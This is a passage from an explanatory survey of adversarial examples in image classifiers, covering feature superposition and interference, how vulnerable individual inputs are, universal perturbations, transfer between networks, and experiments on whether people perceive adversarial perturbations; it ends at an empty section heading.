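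The correlation also doesn't show that fewer dimensions cause robustness. Adversarial training makes a network's answers harder to change, which could both raise its robust accuracy and force the search to move further from noise. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, because robust networks compress the whole perceptual manifold instead of just ignoring certain features. But a network that ignored many faint patterns might well show the same compression. A direct test would be to reduce the number of dimensions without adversarial training and see whether robust accuracy rises.

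Geometry also explains little about the direction of a perturbation. An attacker who knows that the "dog" region is close to a photograph of a cat still doesn't know which pixels to change, or why the same change often fools another network. That closeness doesn't explain the result of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiment either, since the region could pass close to every image in a direction that has nothing to do with real dogs.

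## Does the way networks pack features together explain them?

Some researchers try to explain which pixels an attacker has to change by looking at how a network stores its features. A feature, such as a floppy ear, is a direction in a layer's activations, and the further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the network represents the feature. A layer with 500 units has 500 dimensions, so at most 500 features can have directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the directions must overlap.

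### Three features in two dimensions

Overlap causes little trouble if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and stores three features, whose directions point 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1=(1,\,0),\qquad v_2=\big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad v_3=\big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big).$$

If the features are present with strengths a₁, a₂ and a₃, the activations are the sum a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃. The next layer reads a feature by measuring how far this sum extends in the feature's direction. For the first feature, the reading is

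$$r_1=a_1-\tfrac12 a_2-\tfrac12 a_3 .$$

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU unit, which replaces negative values with zero, can remove some of it.

| Strengths of the three features | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it appears alone, but it halves the readings when two are present and loses all three when all are present. If each feature independently appears in 5% of images, only about 0.7% of images contain two or more, so the network gains a third feature with few errors.

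An attacker can create combinations of features that natural images rarely contain. Suppose the first feature is "whiskers" and the network detects whiskers when the reading for that feature is above 0.5. Suppose also that an image has whiskers at a strength of 0.6 and neither of the other two features. If the attacker raises each of the other two by 0.15, the whiskers reading falls to 0.45 and the network no longer detects whiskers, although their strength in the image is still 0.6.

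With only three features, this attack is inefficient, because lowering the whiskers themselves by 0.15 has the same effect with a smaller L2 change. The best attack combines the two changes and moves the reading √1.5 (about 1.22) times as far as a change of the same L2 size to the whiskers alone. For k features spread evenly over m dimensions, the factor is √(k/m), which is about 2.2 for 100 features in 20 dimensions.

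### Why networks overlap features, and what it costs

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first linked superposition to adversarial examples in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then restore it. When every feature was usually present, a network with two dimensions and five features kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

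Elhage and colleagues explain this as a balance between the benefit of storing a feature and the cost of interference. In a network without ReLU units, the loss behaves roughly like

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1-\|W_i\|^2\big)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2,$$

where W_i is the direction of feature i and I_i its importance. The first sum falls as the network stores more features, and the second rises as their directions overlap. In such a network, overlap never pays. With ReLU units, the interference from a single feature at full strength becomes ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)², where b_j is a constant the network learns. A negative overlap then costs nothing as long as only one feature is present, and a slightly negative b_j cancels small positive overlaps. These savings depend on the interference staying small, as it usually does on natural inputs.

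According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), Elhage and colleagues also found that, as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to attacks limited to a tenth of the average input's length.

### Changing superposition, and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, proposed that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They first repeated the earlier experiment with 100 features and 20 dimensions, training 30 networks on data of differing sparsity and measuring how many features each network stored per dimension. With the original type of attack, vulnerability rose with this number, with a correlation of about 0.99.

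A more standard attack, which takes one step along the gradient, produced the same general trend, but vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip. They also had to change the data to vary the superposition, which complicates the comparison. They argue that changing the data should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units active for an attacker to use.

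Gorton and Lewis then tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition, by training the same networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At any given sparsity, the resulting networks were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair of networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the robust networks were often less vulnerable than expected from their remaining superposition, so the number of features per dimension can't be all that matters. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others.

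All of these networks restore a list of numbers, and a successful attack increases the error in that list rather than changing a label. To study a real classifier, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at L2 limits of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the full list of features in such a network, so they couldn't count features per dimension and used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of features and rebuilds a layer's activations from a few of them at a time. The activations should be harder to rebuild this way when the layer packs more features together.

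With 8, 16 or 32 features allowed at a time, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can't think of another explanation. But adversarial training might make the activations vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild however much the features overlap.

The autoencoders also had more active features for attacked images. In the last layer tested, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images from a repeated attack, but only to 128 for those from the fast gradient sign method. The increase could come from an attack adding up many small interferences. It could also occur because the autoencoder represents unfamiliar activations inefficiently, since attacked images are unlike those it normally learns from.

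Gorton and Lewis tested whether changing ResNet18's robustness changes its superposition, but they had no way to alter superposition in a real network and see whether robustness changed. Making a network more robust also doesn't always reduce superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska et al. (2025) found that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network effectively uses while making it more robust. The number rose on simple tasks when the network had plenty of capacity, and fell on harder tasks or in smaller networks. A network might still become robust by rearranging its features so that they interfere less, but then counting them wouldn't show how vulnerable it is.

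### Predicting an attack from the arrangement

If the arrangement of features matters more than their number, it should be possible to work out the attack from the arrangement. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with small classifiers. Each input contains evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most. The network compresses the evidence into m dimensions with a matrix W_e and then computes a score for each class c, using a direction w_c. To move an input from class s to class t, the attacker has to raise the difference between their scores. A perturbation δ changes this difference by (w_t − w_s)·W_eδ, so the best perturbation of a given L2 size points along

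$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

Suppose the network stores and reads "dog" along (1, 0), "cat" along (0, 1) and "truck" along (1, −1)/√2. An input has 0.5 units of evidence for a dog, 0.6 for a cat and none for a truck. By the formula, the best way to turn the answer from "cat" to "dog" is to change the evidence for dog, cat and truck in the proportions 1, −1 and √2.

| Evidence for dog, cat and truck | Correct label | Score for dog | Score for cat | Network's answer |
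|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.60, 0 | Cat | 0.50 | 0.60 | Cat |
| 0.53, 0.57, 0.042 | Cat | 0.56 | 0.54 | Dog |

The largest change is to the evidence for a truck. That evidence has nothing to do with either animal, but the network partly counts it as evidence for a dog and against a cat. If "truck" pointed along (1, 1)/√2 instead, it would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so the best attack would not change it, and an attack of the same size would fail. Both arrangements put three classes in two dimensions, so the amount of compression doesn't determine the attack.

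Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted direction with the perturbations found by a standard attack. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is weaker evidence for the superposition explanation than it seems, because the formula gives the best direction for any linear network, with or without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also points out that an attack formula doesn't by itself show that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

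Removing the superposition is a better test. When the network had one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and also found that robust accuracy fell as more classes shared each dimension. The table gives robust accuracy for perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | Original, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Original, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
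|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

The replicators trained their networks for four times as many steps, which they think explains the higher scores in two dimensions. They attribute the lower scores in five dimensions to a stronger attack, which used settings described in the paper but missing from the released code.

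They also found a cosine similarity of 1.00 between the attacks and the formula in all three configurations they tried. But the attacks matched the formula even in networks without superposition, where they failed to change the label. The unrelated directions were also too weak a baseline, because random directions that happened to fool the network already had an average similarity to the formula of 0.64 with six classes in two dimensions, and 0.21 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. The replication covers only toy models, so it doesn't independently test the results for image classifiers.

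### Why an attack might transfer

Rotating all of a network's feature directions together doesn't change the overlaps between them, so it doesn't change the best attack. Two networks that learn the same arrangement should therefore be vulnerable to the same perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues varied how often evidence for different classes appeared together in the training data, then compared networks that had started from different random weights.

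| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of arrangements | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 0.47 | 33% |
| Linked across all classes in a ring | 0.92 | 98% |

The similarity figures are for six classes and the transfer rates for seven, both in two dimensions. The replication found the same trend with different magnitudes, but its results differed on how the data shape the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues propose that features that often occur together move apart because this avoids interference. The replicators saw this only when the network was wide enough. In narrower networks, such features tilted towards each other and eventually shared a direction, as Elhage and colleagues had observed.

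### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. From the overlaps between the class directions, they predicted how an attack from one class to another would affect the scores of the remaining classes. They correlated these predictions with the effects of real perturbations. Their results for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 2/255 are in the table.

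| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation is high when the layer is narrow, and the same pattern appeared in two other network designs. This is partly a result of the set-up, because when the layer has two dimensions, all ten scores depend on only two numbers. Any move from one class towards another therefore has to shift the other eight scores in a largely predictable way.

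The last column counts against the idea that this overlap makes the classifiers vulnerable. Average overlap falls by four fifths from the first row to the last, yet accuracy under attack hardly changes. Of the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, about 20% are still classified correctly under attack with two dimensions, and about 15% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that adversarial vulnerability isn't just a lack of capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise degraded images rose from 50.2% to 77.2% as the layer widened, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That seems right, but the figures also suggest that something other than overlap between classes makes the wider networks vulnerable. It could be interference between features in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't measure.

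Networks can also develop overlap without a narrow layer. Training a vision transformer with weight decay, a common method of keeping weights small, reduced its effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. The correlation describes only the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds.

The explanation of why attacks transfer is also incomplete. Stevinson and colleagues ran experiments starting from a transformer pretrained on millions of other images. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions spread out evenly in an order that differed between runs. If shared arrangements of classes were the only reason attacks transfer, attacks on such networks should transfer poorly. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

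### A rival to real patterns, or their mechanism?

Superposition could explain why some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are so fragile. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and fragile in one where it overlaps with other features. The pattern would then come from the data, but its fragility would come from the network. This is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' finding that changing only the training images can make networks more robust. Images rebuilt from robust features may contain fewer features, so a network trained on those images may overlap its features less.

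However, interference can mislead a network even when the perturbation contains no pattern that predicts the target class. The attack on the whiskers reading, for example, needed only two unrelated features. Such a perturbation would count as a bug by the definition in the bugs-versus-features debate, but it could still fool other networks if they had learned the same arrangement of features. Transfer would then not be good evidence that a perturbation contains a real pattern.

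Gorton and Lewis say that their account also covers the relabelling experiment, because perturbations combine useful features that interfere with one another. The toy model suggests how this could work. In the best attack on one of k features spread evenly over m dimensions, the target feature accounts for m/k of the perturbation's squared length. That is two thirds for three features in two dimensions, but only a fifth for 100 features in 20. A new network could learn the target class from this part. It would learn nothing about natural images from the rest, so interference alone can't explain why networks trained with fixed targets did far better than chance on ordinary photographs.

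To test whether interference between overlapping features is the main cause of adversarial examples in a large network, researchers could train two copies on the same images and penalise overlap in one of them. They would then have to check that both still relied on the same faint patterns to classify natural images. If fooling the copy with less overlap took much larger perturbations, interference would be the main cause. If it were just as easy to fool, the faint patterns would be fragile for some other reason. Making the layers wider wouldn't reliably reduce overlap, because a larger network may use the extra room to store more features.

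An easier experiment would use an existing network. A sparse autoencoder could divide the changes an attack makes inside the network into features that predict the target class in natural photographs and features that don't. Researchers could then undo the changes to each group separately and see whether the network recovers the correct label. Exploratory work by Stevinson and colleagues suggests this is feasible in most layers. They passed the activations of attacked images through autoencoders for a version of CLIP, and in three of the four layers they tested, the network still misclassified at least 98% of the images. In the last layer, 11% of attacked images regained the correct label, but the autoencoder also caused errors on 14% of unaltered images. An experiment there would have to separate the effect of the attack from the autoencoder's errors.

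## Can we predict which inputs and which models will fail?

A network's accuracy on unaltered images is a poor predictor of its accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, for example, the undefended network on RobustBench is about as accurate on unaltered images as Bartoldson and colleagues' network, but the undefended network fails on every image under attack.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found this kind of mismatch on MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They attacked six classifiers and measured how much, on average, they had to change the training digits to reduce each classifier's accuracy to zero. The table converts their figures to brightness steps per pixel, out of 255.

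| Classifier | Test error | Average change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight decay | 7.4% | 16 steps |
| Linear, stronger weight decay | 9.4% | 26 steps |
| Linear, extreme weight decay | 20% | 36 steps |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 15 steps |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 17 steps |
| Linear, on features from an autoencoder | 1.9% | 22 steps |

The least accurate classifier was the hardest to fool. Among the three classifiers with test errors below 2%, fooling the one built on an autoencoder took about 50% more change to the input than fooling the smaller of the two ordinary networks.

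Test error counts mistakes on collected images, where adversarial examples almost never appear by chance. Szegedy and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to nearly every natural image. They compare them to the rational numbers, which have zero total length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point. When they added random noise so strong that people could hardly read the digits in the images, the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial perturbations about a sixteenth of that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

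They also found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. The useful question for an undefended network is therefore how much each image must change before the network misclassifies it.

### How close each image is to an error

*Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the decision boundary of a conventional network as close to almost every input, but some inputs are much closer than others. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training images differ greatly in their distance to the boundary. Testing with a single limit on perturbation size hides these differences. If the limit is 0.5, an image that fails at 0.1 and one that fails at 0.4 both count as failures.

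An approximate distance can be calculated without running an attack. If the network is roughly linear near an image x with label y, the L2 distance to the boundary with another class t is about

$$d_t(x)\approx\frac{Z(x)_y-Z(x)_t}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(Z(x)_y-Z(x)_t\big)\big\|_2}.$$

The numerator is the correct class's lead in logits, and the denominator is how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. If the correct class leads by 3 on two images, and the lead can shrink by 10 per unit of distance on the first and by 2 on the second, the distances are 0.3 and 1.5. The network is equally confident about both images, but the second needs five times as much change.

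Confidence alone is enough to predict which inputs are vulnerable only in simple cases, such as a linear classifier with two classes, where the slope is the same everywhere. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) gives a proof for one such case, in which each class follows a bell curve and one class is more spread out. There, the probability the classifier gives to the true class can serve as an estimate of an example's vulnerability, and examples from the more spread-out class tend to be more vulnerable.

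*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) was an early attempt at such a forecast for neural networks. It scores how hard it should be to push an image into a particular class, based on how the network's outputs respond to each input value. The score was accurate enough for that paper's experiments, and its averages for pairs of classes could be compared with the difficulty of real attacks. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2019) instead uses distances between classes to identify the classes most at risk. But a forecast that works for one attack may fail for another, because a better attack can find a shorter path to the decision boundary.

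Distances between classes also help to predict how robust a network can become on a data set. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares altered versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, including digits in pure black and white, blurred digits and photographs with stronger colours. Robust accuracy generally rose with the distance between classes, but there were counterexamples, so this distance can't explain all the differences in robustness between data sets.

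### One perturbation for many images

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single perturbation can change a network's answer on most images. Different images therefore have related weak spots, and an attacker doesn't have to search afresh for each one. The method starts with a perturbation of zero and goes through a set of training images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the method finds the smallest extra change that would do so, adds it, and shrinks the total back to the size limit if necessary.

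"Universal adversarial perturbations" reports that, for each of six networks, a single perturbation changed the label of between 77.8% and 93.7% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Each perturbation was made using 10,000 separate training images and changed each colour value by at most 10 brightness steps. With only 500 training images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, a perturbation still fooled one of the networks on more than 30% of new images.

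To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculated the shortest perturbation that would change the label of each of many images, and looked for directions that these perturbations had in common. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed the label of nearly 38% of new images. A completely random perturbation of the same length changed 10%, and one made with their own method changed about 85%. The decision boundary near one image therefore tends to face the same way as the boundary near others.

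Blocking a few of these perturbations doesn't remove the weakness. After the network was trained further on images with universal perturbations added, a new perturbation fooled it on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. After a second round of this training, the figure was 80.0%.

The perturbations also worked on networks other than the ones they were computed for, changing between 39.2% and 74.0% of labels, depending on the pair of networks. Most of the new labels came from a few "dominant" classes, so an attacker can often predict which wrong label the network will give. The experiments are consistent with two explanations for this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that the dominant classes occupy large regions of the space of images. Ilyas and colleagues instead regard universal perturbations as non-robust features, in which case the perturbation would contain strong evidence for the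 dominant class.

### Evidence on transfer between networks

Szegedy and colleagues reported the first evidence that ordinary adversarial examples transfer between neural networks. In one experiment, they split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits each, trained two networks of different designs on one half and a third on the other, and tested each network on the adversarial digits made for the others. The table gives the error rates for the smallest changes that fooled the first network (about 15 brightness steps per pixel) and for the same changes enlarged to about 26 steps.

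| Digits given to the second network | Error, smallest changes | Error, enlarged changes |
|---|---|---|
| Made for a network trained on the same half | 6% and 26% | 96% and 98% |
| Made for a network trained on the other half | 5% to 8% | 22% to 50% |
| With random noise of the same size | 2% to 3% | 3% |

A perturbation that also fools a network trained on the other half of the digits can't depend only on quirks of the half the first network was trained on. But perturbations transferred much more reliably between networks trained on the same digits, even though their designs differed. So some of the transfer probably comes from quirks of the shared training set, which are neither a fault of one model nor a pattern in digits generally.

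Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, explained why enlarging a perturbation helps it fool a second model. They measured how far an MNIST network's decision boundary was from the original digit in the direction of an attack, and the average was 1.64. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 nearer or further in the same direction. An attack that goes slightly too far for the first network will therefore usually fool the second. The gap grew to 0.63 when the second network had received an early form of adversarial training. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of the nearest digit of another class.

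They then estimated how many directions at right angles to one another lead to an error. For a linear classifier whose boundary is at distance d, an attacker with an L2 limit of ε has at most

$$k=\Big\lfloor\big(\varepsilon/d\big)^2\Big\rfloor$$

such directions, up to the number of input values. At a distance of 1 and a limit of 5, that makes 25. On a fully connected MNIST network, Tramèr and colleagues found 44 on average and more than 200 for the most vulnerable digits. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second network. Between two convolutional networks, only about 2 of 15 did.

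These experiments allow perturbations up to a size of 5, which shifts each pixel by about 46 brightness steps if spread evenly. That is more than the changes Carlini and Wagner considered close to noticeable, so the counts don't show that networks share this many directions when perturbations are small enough for people to overlook.

Some weaknesses shared by several kinds of model can be predicted from the data alone, without using a network. To test classifiers that tell 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues moved each digit an L2 distance of 4 in the direction from the average image of its own class to that of the other. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. The correct digit was still obvious, although some images showed a faint "ghost" of another digit.

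### Do networks that share patterns fail together?

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features could explain transfer. They trained networks of five designs on the fixed-target images from their relabelling experiment, which they had perturbed using an ordinary ResNet-50, and tested these networks on ordinary photographs. They also trained ordinary networks of the same designs and measured how often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled these ordinary networks.

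The network designs that learned more from the perturbations were also fooled more often. The same relationship appeared when Ilyas and colleagues counted a transfer only if the second network gave the attacker's chosen label. Nakkiran's non-transferring examples also fit the pattern, since new networks learned nothing useful from them. But the comparison covered only five designs. A design that resembles ResNet-50 might also learn more from the perturbations and be fooled more often because it learns in a similar way. The result links transfer to shared features but doesn't show why the networks share them.

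The features that let adversarial examples transfer needn't be faint. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer more often than those made on ordinary ones. An analysis of which pixels influenced each answer suggests that this is because robust networks rely more on meaningful parts of an image and tend to rely on the same parts as one another. An attack on one of them therefore has to alter something that other networks also use. *PubDef* (2023) gives some evidence that perturbations from robust networks also vary along relatively few directions, but only for three CIFAR-10 images.

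### Where transfer fails

Two models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without being fooled by the same ones. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by altering images of 3s and 7s so that two pixels near the centre had the same sign in every 7 and opposite signs in every 3. A linear classifier can't use this mark, because neither pixel indicates the digit on its own, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two values and tell the digits apart perfectly. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two classifiers. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each classifier, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

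An attacker usually has to use a larger perturbation for an adversarial example to transfer, even between similar networks, as Carlini and Wagner found on CIFAR-10. Targeted transfer is even harder, because the second network must give the attacker's chosen label rather than any wrong label. In Nakkiran's ordinary attacks at 8/255, a new network gave the chosen label only about half the time.

Transfer can also depend on where the attacker makes the change. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, trained ten CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their random starting point. Perturbations added to the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the one they were made for. Perturbations added directly to a network's internal activations fooled that network but mostly failed on the others, with some success only at the first layer tested.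 The smallest perturbation limit they tested was 0.25 per value, far above 8/255 if pixels run from 0 to 1, so the result for images may not hold for imperceptible changes.

They explain the difference with two networks that give identical answers but store their activations in different directions. An image perturbation must then have exactly the same effect on both. Now suppose an attacker makes the best possible change to the first network's activations and adds the same change to the second's. If the second set of directions is a random rotation of the first in H dimensions, the effect on the second network, as a share of the effect on the first, has an average size of about

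$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}.$$

With 512 dimensions, this is 3.5%, and the change is as likely to help the second network as to harm it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. They found that, in other kinds of model, attacks on activations carried over between models whose internal representations were closely aligned, such as copies fine-tuned from the same starting model.

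### What each explanation predicts

The explanations of adversarial examples make different predictions about when networks should fail together.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns in the data | Networks fail together if they learn the same patterns, even from different images, and a new network can learn from the perturbations | Transfer between halves of MNIST, attacks based on class averages, and the five designs tested by Ilyas and colleagues |
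| Shared geometry | Networks that learn similar functions have boundaries in similar places | The small gaps between boundaries and the universal perturbations |
| Shared arrangement of features | Networks fail together if the same features overlap in the same way | Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, in which more attacks transferred as the arrangements became more alike |
| Isolated bugs | An attack fools one network and no other | Nakkiran's non-transferring examples |

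Isolated bugs can't explain most ordinary attacks at the perturbation sizes where attacks commonly transfer between networks. They may still explain many of the smallest perturbations, which often fool only the network they were made for.

Explaining transfer geometrically requires an extra assumption, because the existence theorems don't show that the nearby error lies in the same direction for two networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the first explanation of why adversarial examples carry over between designs and training sets, which was that the networks are close to linear. Two nearly linear networks will share weaknesses if they learn similar weights, and the obvious reason they would is that they learn from similar data. If so, the similarity of the data explains why the networks' boundaries are in the same place.

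Shared patterns are harder to distinguish from a shared arrangement of features. Designs that learn the same patterns from ResNet-50's perturbations may also arrange those patterns in the same way, so the test with five designs fits both explanations. The failure of attacks on activations to transfer between networks doesn't settle the question either, because two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation share an arrangement, even if the same change to their activations has unrelated effects.

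## Do people perceive anything in adversarial images?

An image counts as an adversarial example only if people would still give it the original label. Most researchers limit the size of the change to the image and assume this holds, rather than testing it.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, object to defining adversarial examples as images that models and people judge differently, because no adversarial example could then fool people. They instead define adversarial examples as inputs designed to cause a mistake, which requires a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the viewer. Arithmetic settles whether a number is prime, but an altered photograph no longer shows a real scene against which to check its label. Elsayed and colleagues therefore use the label that people gave the original image,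 and assume that a small change doesn't make it wrong.

Experiments have tested whether people can guess the machine's answer, whether their own judgement shifts slightly towards it, and whether they see a different object altogether.

### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. In seven, they told participants that a machine had labelled some images in surprising ways and asked them to work out which label went with which image. In the other, they asked "What is this?". Many of the images were meaningless patterns rather than altered photographs, though a network confidently labels these patterns as objects.

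Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, recalculated the results as the average share of answers that matched the machine's.

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
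| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with an altered corner, 2 labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
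| Objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 labels and 48 images, a person who guesses matches the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those who had one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on even half of the images.

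Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were recognising objects or ruling out unlikely labels. When the alternatives were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. When the alternatives also suited the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, the alternatives for a pattern with a bright orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano", included "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network remained more than 99% confident with all 1,000 labels available. Dujmović and colleagues also made new static-like patterns, on which people did no better than chance. Even for patterns on which two networks agreed more than 90% of the time, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time.

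The altered digits are the closest of these images to ordinary adversarial examples. People chose the network's label for them only about five percentage points more often than chance, although the attack had changed up to 14% of the pixels. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the network's label when an attack changes every pixel slightly. In the best-known example, a picture of a panda that a network labels "gibbon", the change to each pixel is smaller than one of the 255 brightness steps, so an ordinary image file can't store it.

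Zhou and Firestone suggest that such cases reflect the limits of eyes and screens more than how people recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks fool networks with obvious changes of colour or pose, so eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks.

### Small shifts in people's own judgement

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect what people see. They showed 38 people photographs for about 63 milliseconds, followed by patterns that cut off further processing, and asked them to choose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The perturbations had to fool ten networks at once, some of which first blurred the image roughly as an eye does. Each pixel value changed by up to 32 brightness steps. This is noticeable, but an unhurried viewer would usually still give the original label.

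To check that the perturbations did more than degrade the image, Elsayed and colleagues also added them upside down. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) reanalysed these data and found that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation the right way up. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the attacker's class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbation had some influence on which mistake they made.

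The effect appears even without time pressure. When Veerabadran and colleagues let 50 people look at the cat and dog pictures for as long as they liked, the error rate was 13.5% with the perturbation and 8.9% with the same perturbation turned upside down. They acknowledge that perturbations this large may simply hide the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog.

They therefore ran three experiments with smaller perturbations, no time limit and about 390 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose which looked more like a cat in some rounds and more like a truck in others. A general preference for the clearer version couldn't explain choosing the "cat" version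 for one question and the "truck" version for the other.

With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, people in this experiment chose the version that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at 16 steps they made few errors when labelling a single image, so the original content still determined what they saw.

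Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle patterns in natural images. Perturbations made with transformers followed the edges in the pictures more closely than those made with convolutional networks, and influenced people more. These results don't establish that people use non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a small perturbation can reverse. An attack also shifts robust features slightly, as the debate over the relabelling experiment showed, and people may have responded to those shifts.

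### Perturbations that change what people see

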